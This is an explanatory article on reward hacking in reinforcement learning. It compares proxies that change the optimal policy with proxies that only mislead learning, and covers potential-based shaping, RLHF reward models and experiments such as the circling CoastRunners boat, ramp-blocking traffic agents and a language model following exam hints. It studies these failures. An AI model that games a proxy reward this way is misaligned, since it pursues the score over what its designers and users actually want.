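# Do learned rewards draw reinforcement learning policies toward easy, misleading signals?

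## What it means for a policy to be drawn to an easy, misleading reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots and, since about 2019, to adjust the behaviour of language models. Someone has to decide which behaviour to reward, and small mistakes in that decision can have large effects. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing game in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A person wrote that reward by hand, but many newer systems train on a reward that is itself a model, fitted to people's judgements of good and bad behaviour. How far the problems with hand-written rewards carry over to fitted ones is a separate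 question.

### Policies, returns and proxies

An agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings at each step and takes an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and training gradually raises the probability of the actions that led to reward.

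Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The best policy under a given reward is the one with the highest expected return.

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. In experiments, researchers use it to judge the agent but not to train it. The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on. It may be a written rule, a trained reward model or the verdict of another language model, the three types that *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a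 clean example, in which a language model answers multiple-choice exam questions, some of which come with a hint. On the hinted questions, the proxy reward is 1 for the answer in the hint, while the true reward is 1 for the correct answer, so a model that learns to follow hints is reward hacking.

A proxy reward can differ from the true reward simply because it omits something. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although their true rewards are 1 and 2.

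Designers also deliberately add rewards. When the behaviour they want is far from anything the untrained agent does, they often reward intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. One variety, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a number called its potential, adds only the discounted difference between the potentials of successive states to the reward, and leaves the best policy unchanged. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term also gives the policy something new to exploit. Even a sensible-looking reward can lead an agent into a dead end. The experiments in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) penalize a simulated robot at every step for its distance from a goal on the other side of a wall. Walking straight ahead reduces the penalty at first but leaves the robot stuck facing the wall.

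The usual way to train a language model on a reward is the policy gradient. The policy produces a batch of outputs, each output y gets a score, and subtracting the policy's current average score gives A(y). The policy's parameters θ then move in proportion to A(y) ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of producing y. The gradient term is the direction that makes y more likely, so outputs that score above the average gain probability and outputs below it lose some. The rule doesn't compare an output with the best possible one, and an output that the policy never produces adds nothing to the update, however well it would have scored.

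### Rewards fitted to human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written reward with one fitted to human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting people's judgements of the model's outputs, fitting a reward model to them, and training the policy against that model. The method became famous with ChatGPT. According to Lambert, it is now one of several stages in finishing a language model, alongside training on answers that a program can check.

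The judgements are usually comparisons. A person sees two outputs, a and b, and picks one, and the reward model (a network that gives each output a score r) has to predict the pick. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions the same.

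Training then raises the score of the policy's outputs, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A coefficient called beta sets the penalty's strength. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty is largest where the new policy often produces something that the starting model hardly ever produced, so it discourages unusual outputs whether they are good or bad.

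In the standard setup that Lambert describes, language-model training also differs from the thermostat in having no chain of states. The model gets a prompt, writes one complete answer and receives one score, usually without discounting. "Far away" must then mean that the policy seldom writes that kind of answer, because there are no steps to count. So behaviour is best defined as "easy to reach" if the current policy is likely to produce it, or would be after small changes.

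### A coin and a goal

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin two steps to its left and a goal ten steps to its right. Reaching either one ends the episode (a single complete attempt), and the discount factor is 0.99. The proxy gives 0.1 for the coin and 1 for the goal. The designer cares only about the goal, so the true reward gives nothing for the coin. The coin is a misleading signal, meaning a part of the proxy that rewards behaviour the true reward does not, or that leads away from the best behaviour.

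Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and walking straight to the coin is worth 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.10, so the proxy correctly ranks the goal well above the coin. But if an untrained agent steps left or right with equal chance, it reaches the coin first five times in six. This is because the chance of reaching one end first is the distance to the other end divided by the length of the corridor (10/12). In about one training run in six, the agent would reach the coin ten times in a row before it ever reached the goal.

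Meeting the coin first traps the agent only if it acts on a handful of early samples or heads greedily for the best reward it has found so far. A random walk earns about 0.18 on average because one walk in six ends at the goal, and that is nearly twice the coin's value. A policy gradient computed exactly, over every possible walk, would start by pushing the agent to the right.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model foraging animals as greedy learners. The learner starts at a small reward at one end of a line of sites, with a larger, undiscovered reward at the other end. On most steps it moves toward the best reward it has visited, and on a fraction ε of steps it moves to a random neighbouring site. Until it finds the far reward, every greedy step takes it back toward the near one. If the corridor agent follows this rule after its first coin,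 it will reach the goal before the coin about once in 66,000 episodes, even if it explores on half of its steps.

This failure is misled learning: the proxy's best policy is good, but training stalls at an easier and worse one. It is an old worry in the field, and researchers have standard tests for it. One, in *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a chain of states that pays 1/1000 at the near end and 1 at the far end. Another is RiverSwim, still in use in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), where an agent can take 5 at once at one end of a river or swim against the current for 10,000 at the other. (Stopping at the near reward isn't always a mistake. Wolfe and Plotkin's forager lives on what it collects while it learns, and if the far reward is ten steps off and only two and a half times as large, its best strategy is never to explore. A designer who cares about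 the finished policy is in a different position.)

If the coin instead reappears every two steps, and the episode continues after the agent takes it, collecting it forever is worth 0.1 × (0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …), or about 4.9, more than five times the value of the goal. Staying by the coin is now the proxy's best policy, but it earns no true reward. This is a changed optimum, meaning that the policy that maximises the proxy is bad by the true reward. A much smaller coin would also change the optimum, since even at 0.02, collecting it forever is worth more than the goal. Discounting can have the same effect in the original corridor. With γ below about 0.75, the single coin is worth more than the goal, because ten steps of discounting shrink the goal's value so much.

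Both agents go left and take the coin, but they can be told apart by comparing their proxy scores with the score for the wanted behaviour. In the original corridor, walking to the goal scores 0.90 and the stuck agent scores 0.10, so the agent is failing even by the reward it trains on. With the recurring coin, walking to the goal still scores 0.90 but the agent scores 4.9, so it is doing what the proxy rewards. More exploration, more samples or a better optimiser can help a misled learner reach the goal, but under a changed optimum they bring the agent to the coin sooner. An agent can also move from one condition to the other. Skalse and colleagues do not assume that training finds the best policy, since it often finds a worse one, and they note that better optimisation can cause sudden changes in behaviour. A flaw that affects only the proxy's highest-scoring policies may do no harm for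 years because no learner finds them.

A policy can be misled even when the reward is correct. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, define deceptive games as games whose reward structure leads away from the best policy, for instance because early rewards discourage further exploration. The score in such a game is the true reward, but learners can still get stuck. For language models, the closest published match to the whole distinction is in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). It separates the familiar case, in which a bad output gets such a high proxy reward that maximising that reward ruins the result, from a case in which an output with a middling reward attracts probability and slows training.

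Both failures differ from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

### From written rewards to learned ones

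The argument that learned rewards will mislead in the way that written ones do has three premises:

1. Learned rewards contain misleading signals.
2. These signals are easier to reach than the behaviour people want.
3. Optimisers favour what is easy to reach beyond what its reward warrants.

Therefore the distortion known from hand-written rewards carries over to learned ones.

It is hard to deny that learned rewards generally contain misleading signals. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, when all stochastic policies are considered, any two rewards are hackable unless both rank all policies in the same order or one is constant. Hardly any learned reward will meet either condition. But the theorem covers all policies, including ones that no training run would ever reach, so it gives little indication of how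 much harm to expect. Casper and colleagues identify a more concrete source of misleading signals. People can rate an answer more highly because it sounds confident, even when it is wrong, and the reward model learns from those ratings.

Casper and colleagues also say that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies. The corridor example suggests how both claims could be true. A person who watches two whole episodes, one spent circling the coin and one ending at the goal, will prefer the second, and a reward fitted to many such choices will be low for collecting coins. If the same person sees only three-step clips, an agent picking up a coin may well look better than one walking along an empty corridor.

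Whether a policy can reach misleading rewards more easily than accurate ones depends on how it behaves at the start of training. Lambert stresses that RLHF begins from a capable pretrained model, whereas classical agents begin with random behaviour. A pretrained model may already write good answers more often than bad ones that the reward model scores highly, in which case good answers are the easier way to earn reward. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy, wrong rewards have a negligible effect over a bounded period of training if the outputs that receive them are improbable enough at the start. Those rewards may matter more if training continues for longer.

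The premise about optimisers depends on the words "beyond what its reward warrants". If the proxy rewards the misleading behaviour most, any competent optimiser will end up there, with or without a bias toward easy things. That bias matters for misled learning. Exact gradients would have saved the agent in the corridor, but Shang and colleagues show that the bias can be severe even with them. When a mediocre output starts out likelier than the best one, training can stall near it for an arbitrarily long time. A changed optimum doesn't require the bias, but it does require a stronger claim about the reward model, that misleading signals make behaviour score higher than the behaviour people want. A policy that scores well with the reward model and badly with people could have got there by either route. The way to distinguish them is to score the wanted behaviour with the same reward model and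 see whether it scores higher than the policy's behaviour.

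## When a hand-written bonus changes which behaviour is best

Like the recurring coin in the corridor, a bonus that looks small next to the main payment can outweigh it by coming round many times. If an agent can collect a bonus b every k steps for as long as it likes, the discounted total is

b × γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus that the agent can collect every ten steps adds up to about 9.5 times the size of a single bonus, and with γ = 0.999, about 99 times. Without discounting, the total from any bonus that the agent can collect forever eventually exceeds any single reward.

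### Agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

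Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal just past the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the last move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the bicycle to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right. A move right between positions now gives 2 and a move left gives −1, so each trip back and forth gives a net reward of 1. The bicycle can collect unlimited reward by repeating this trip forever, so the 100 for reaching the goal is not enough to make it finish.

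Whether this bonus changes the best behaviour depends on the discount factor γ as well as the bonus's size. A bicycle at the fourth position can reach the goal at once for a reward of 100, or turn back and shuttle between the third and fourth positions forever, collecting the bonus. Shuttling is worth about 49 at γ = 0.99, so reaching the goal is still better, but about 124 at γ = 0.996, which makes shuttling better.

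*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar case from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in which designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly.

In both cases, the designers had added the bonus as guidance, but the circling racing boat had only the score that came with its game, CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but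 still scored an average of 20% more than human players.

The agent's 20% margin over human players doesn't by itself prove that the bonus changed which behaviour is best, since those players may have collected points less efficiently than a finishing boat could. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's statement that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

In 2016, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but it also warned that a neural network used to work out rewards could have regions of high reward that match no real goal.

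The Atari games are a less clear case. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) cite a 2019 study by Toromanoff and colleagues in which agents playing Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist kept repeating a trajectory that gave a small reward. Pan and colleagues call this trajectory sub-optimal. If better play would have earned more of the reward that the agents trained on, their learning was misled. But agents usually train on a discounted return, and a quick loop can maximise that return even when it leads to a poor final score. To tell which happened, we would need to compare the loop's discounted return with that of good play in the same game.

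### Shaping that no cycle can exploit

A simple fix for Klassen's bicycle is to make the bonus for each move equal the change in potential. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move right still gains 3, but a move left now loses 3. With the penalty of 1 per move, moving right and then back left earns 2 and then loses 4, for a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

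Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this works in general. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s, which can be any number, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that was best before is still best, and no new policy joins them. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, and trace the idea of shaping itself to Skinner's work with animals in the 1930s.)

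The proof takes a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

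Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop sum to zero. With discounting, an agent can earn a positive shaping reward at every step of a loop, but the discounted total is no greater than for any other route from the same place, so the main reward decides between them. Suppose an agent stands ten steps from a goal, the potential is minus the distance, and γ = 0.99. Standing still earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 in shaping reward on every step, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 if the agent never moves. Walking to the goal, where the potential is zero, also earns a discounted total of 10.

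When episodes stop after a fixed time, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and the agent can influence it by choosing which state it ends in. Forbes and colleagues describe Grzes's 2017 remedy of setting the potential to zero at the final step, whatever state the agent is in.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that if a designer knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to keep the best policies. With any other bonus, there are two routes from some state whose total bonuses differ by some amount d. If the main reward makes the route with the smaller bonus better by d/2, adding the bonus puts the other route ahead by d/2 and changes the best policy.

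Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that the converse still holds when the designer knows much more. It holds if, wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. This condition covers a designer who knows that the agent moves one square at a time on a grid but doesn't know where the walls are.

But "necessary" here means only that, for any other bonus, the best policy changes in some compatible environment with some main reward. It may stay the same in the designer's own environment, as it does in Klassen's bicycle example at γ = 0.99.

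The theorem's classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, but in current systems the guidance often changes during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to time-varying potentials in 2012, which partly closes this gap. The larger problem is that the theorem preserves whichever policy is best under the designer's original main reward. In RLHF, the reward model usually serves as that main reward, so if it ranks the wrong behaviour highest, potential-based shaping will keep that behaviour optimal.

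### When a flawed reward could lead to hacking, and when it does

The hackable pairs of rewards that Skalse and colleagues describe can arise with or without shaping. In their formal definition, J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

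Small changes in the reward values can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose that cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and that the proxy gives 1 for each room. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the proxy never reverses the true ranking of two cleaning plans, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is truly better than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5) but the proxy scores it lower (1 against 2).

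A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues ask only when optimising a proxy *could* make behaviour worse. They call their definitions conservative and don't settle when a hackable proxy might be safe in practice, for example because the optimisation is limited. The bicycle bonus at γ = 0.99 is hackable because it reverses the order of some bad policies, but riding to the goal is still the best policy.

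So we need experiments to find out how often hackable rewards do damage. Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic set in 2022, using four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of the policy network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

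Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In one of the sudden cases, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short average commutes, but the proxy favours high average speed. Policies with small networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp. Highway cars far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the ramp cars stayed stopped.

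The larger networks raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward, as one would expect if the proxy's best policy was bad and the smaller networks had been too weak to find it. If the problem were misled learning, a more capable learner should have done better on both. The evidence from the other axes is weaker. With more precise actions in traffic, or better infection data in the COVID task, the true reward fell but the proxy stayed about level.

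In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated over the trajectories that Pan and colleagues sampled, but reward hacking still occurred.

The count of five deserves some caution. In the insulin task, the proxy measures medical risk and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, at a higher total cost. Many people would not call that a failure. And in one Riverraid task, where the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, more capable agents generally flew better and scored more points in the actual game. (A few of them found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which is a very safe place to be.)

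### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write shaping rewards as code, and they can repeat the mistake made in the bicycle example. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and asked for a reward function. They then trained an agent with that reward using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Most of the tasks take place on small grids. In DoorKey, for instance, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

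One reward function for the larger DoorKey grid added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could walk forward forever would collect a discounted total of 2 from this bonus. Turning corners would reduce that somewhat, but the environment's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

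The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. In the "revised" column, the language model could rewrite its function up to three times after seeing the results of short trial runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model-written, one attempt | Model-written, revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
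| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped most where the agent almost never reached the goal without them. Where it could already make progress, they often did harm, and hand-written functions did the most harm on FourRooms. On the larger DoorKey grid, Wang and colleagues attribute about 96% of the variation in success to differences between the reward functions and very little to chance in training, though the uncertainty interval runs from 66% to 100%. This estimate doesn't show whether a bad function changed which policy was best or only misled every learner in the same way.

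The revisions worked partly because the language model received warnings about typical mistakes, such as bonuses that pile up. One automatic check flagged any function under which the agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. This check was crude, and switching it off in a small three-run test on KeyCorridor raised success from 71% to 100%. When Wang and colleagues gave the same general advice to a model writing its function in one attempt, the advantage of revising became uncertain. They compared three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

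Only a very simple environment allows an exact account of where the proxy's reward comes from. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built one with 25 squares, four of them dirty, and a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei defines a cost of 1 for each patch of dirt that the robot covers, and 1 more if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has then been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so over any episode

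gain in proxy = true reward + cost

The sensor gives nearly the same final score for covering and delivering. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded policy that covers everything ended with a proxy score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while one that delivers everything it can ended with a proxy score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. But covering takes a single action, while delivery requires a trip to the bin before the robot can pick up anything else. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, covering earns the higher discounted proxy score because its rewards come sooner.

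Osei then trained an agent on the proxy, using one fixed layout. It finished with a proxy score of 23 and no deliveries. The separate check of the equation implies a score of 22 for the same run, and the difference is unexplained. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

That improvement was not due to the penalty alone. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei had added the demonstrations because random exploration easily leads to covering dirt but seldom to the whole sequence of finding it, picking it up, reaching the bin and dropping it there. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards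 that of the first agent, so removing the incentive to take the shortcut had not been enough to make the robot learn the longer route.

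## When a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged but misleads learning

The clearest evidence of misled learning comes from deceptive games. In these games the agent trains on the true reward, so a badly written bonus can't be the cause.

### Games built as traps

Bontrager and colleagues tested A2C, a policy-gradient method in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect from each state. They trained five agents on each of four games for five million frames per agent. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which can simulate the results of their moves but have only 40 milliseconds to choose each one.

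In DeceptiCoins, two paths lead to the exit. The near path offers gold coins immediately, the far path has more, and an agent that enters one can't get back to the other. A2C learned the better path on the two smallest levels, though the second took several times as long. On the largest level it ended up taking the near path and scoring 2 points, while one planner averaged 4. The other five planners scored 2 or less, so a little lookahead doesn't guarantee a better score. The agent starts next to the near path, and an untrained policy usually enters it.

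Discounting probably doesn't justify choosing 2 points over 4. At γ = 0.99, the 4 points would have to arrive about 69 steps later than the 2 points to be worth less, which is unlikely because the levels are small.

In Flower, the agent earns points by picking flowers, which start as worthless seeds and grow until they are worth 10, so the best strategy is to wait before picking them. The agent's score rose while it was learning where the flowers were, then dropped once it could move between them so quickly that they had no time to grow. It finished with an average of 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planner.

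In the game Invest, the agent must lose points before it can gain any. A green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 steps, a red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and a blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. An untrained agent bumps into all three and scores fairly well. Early in training, the agents learned to avoid the bankers because the loss is immediate, and their scores fell. Later, all five agents learned to invest with the green banker, run to a far corner and wait for the money, although the corner has no effect on the payment. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that the agent once happened to be standing there when the money arrived, and they compare its habit to the "superstitions" that Skinner reported in pigeons.

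Some of this caution made sense under a discounted objective, because at γ = 0.99 an investment with the blue banker is worth about −0.95. But the agents also gave up investing with the red banker, which is worth about 1.2, more than the 0.7 from the green banker.

### Lava, walls and a safe kind of shaping

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem doesn't cover how the agent learns during training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) examines this learning process in 160 training runs with PPO. The agent has to cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. SimpleCrossing has a wall instead of lava. The layout changes with every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a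 7×7 or 5×5 area around itself. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, less a deduction for slowness, and an episode stops after 324 steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials: minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. They scaled both to equal −1 at the start. They set the potential to zero whenever an episode ended at the goal or in the lava, as the guarantee requires.

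Under that rule, stepping into the lava can earn a larger immediate reward than stepping toward the goal. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. A step into the lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, which gives a reward of about +0.5. The best ordinary step forward covers one square of a total distance of about 8.5, so it gives only about +0.12.

Dying is still never the best choice. From the halfway point, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 whether the agent dies at once or walks all the way to the goal, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent that walks to the goal receives its 0.5 gradually and also gets the task reward. But the lava is much closer than the goal, and a new agent has hardly ever reached the goal, so it has little experience of the task reward.

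The table shows results on LavaCrossing, with ten runs in each row. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes during the first 500,000 of three million training steps that ended in lava. "Average success" is the success rate averaged over all of training.

| Added reward | View | Early deaths | Average success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7×7 | 22.5% | 56% | 76% |
| Straight-line potential | 7×7 | 53.3% | 45% | 61% |
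| Shortest-path potential | 7×7 | 28.9% | 84% | 93% |
| None | 5×5 | 18.7% | 44% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential | 5×5 | 58.2% | 45% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 5×5 | 43.0% | 79% | 89% |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths with either view. But early deaths don't explain which agents learned the task. With the smaller view, the shortest-path potential also more than doubled early deaths, yet its agents learned much faster than the unshaped ones. After about 100,000 steps, unshaped agents mostly stopped dying and instead failed by running out of time, usually without having found the gap. The shortest-path potential leads an agent to the gap, while the straight-line one often leads it to the lava. The straight-line potential had no clear effect on learning speed in this task, but on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view it reduced average success from 94% to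 82%.

In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, all ten unshaped runs learned the task, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did, and nobody has explained why. In almost every episode, those three agents were still moving in loops when time ran out. One possible cause is the small reward that discounting creates for standing still far from a goal. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

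Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate the shaped returns, but did not test this. With only ten runs per condition, the difference between three failures and two is not meaningful.

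They also tried a bonus outside the theorem's protection. It used the same straight-line distance, but it rewarded the agent for getting closer and charged nothing for moving away. None of the 20 runs learned the task. This bonus belongs with the bicycle, because it changes the optimum. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions. Near the goal, each round earns about 0.118, for a discounted total of about 2.0 if it never stops. From two squares away, finishing is worth only about 1.2, bonus included. (On LavaCrossing these agents had the lowest early death rate of all, 7.7%.)

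### A distractor on the wrong side of the start

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) puts the misleading signal in the task itself. The agent starts in the middle of a chain of states. A goal twenty steps to the right gives a reward of 1 each time the agent tries to step further right from it. A distractor fifteen steps to the left gives 0.01 each time the agent steps left from it. An episode lasts 40 steps, and one action in twenty goes the wrong way.

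Without those slips, heading straight for the goal would earn 20 per episode, and shuttling back and forth at the distractor would earn 0.13. The correct behaviour would therefore earn about 150 times as much. But an agent that moves at random collects reward from the distractor in roughly one episode in 90, and from the goal in fewer than one in 1,000.

Devidze compared several ways of adding reward during training, none of which uses expert knowledge of the task:

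- A count bonus rewards the agent for entering states that it has seldom visited, and it shrinks as the visits add up.
- A method called SORS learns an extra reward that ranks the agent's past attempts in the same order as their task scores.
- A method called LIRPG, and a related one of Devidze's own, adjust an extra reward so that training on it should raise the task score.
- Devidze's full method, ExploRS, combines that last learned reward with the count bonus.

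With the distractor in place, all the learned rewards could fail or lead to a worse policy when used without the count bonus. They did even worse on a task where the agent must pick the right key out of ten before going to the goal, but gets a reward of 0.01 for arriving without it. On that task, agents trained with the learned rewards did worse than agents with no added reward. Devidze's explanation is that the distractor creates a local optimum, which the learned rewards then reinforce. This could happen with SORS if the agent has found only the distractor so far. Its best attempts are then the ones that ended there, so a reward fitted to rank those attempts highest will favour going back.

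ExploRS learned best on every task, with or without a distractor. The count bonus keeps the agent exploring until it finds the goal, and the reward can then be learned from a real success.

### Easy parts first

Agents can also neglect a hard skill even when they could learn it alongside an easy one. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace this to two conditions. First, the parts of the task must compete for the same network parameters, so improving one can damage another. Second, the agent must learn from data it generates itself, so it has little to learn from on the parts it does badly.

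Their smallest example has two situations, each with its own correct action. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the policy acts correctly in each, and write u for J(1 − J). The two situations share one parameter, which makes the policy favour the same action in both. Following the exact policy gradient, J₁ and J₂ then change at the rates

J₁: 2u₁² − u₁u₂

J₂: 2u₂² − u₁u₂

Suppose the policy is right half the time in the first situation and a tenth of the time in the second. Then u₁ is 0.25 and u₂ is 0.09, so J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at about 0.006, even though the reward gives both skills equal weight.

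The second skill begins to recover only when the first is nearly complete, and by then it may have sunk so low that it improves very slowly. At J₂ = 0.01, with the first skill fully learned, it improves at a rate of about 0.0002. Learning eventually speeds up, since the only stable end point is a policy that is right in both situations. In a version with eight situations, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before, so a real training run may well end before the policy escapes them all.

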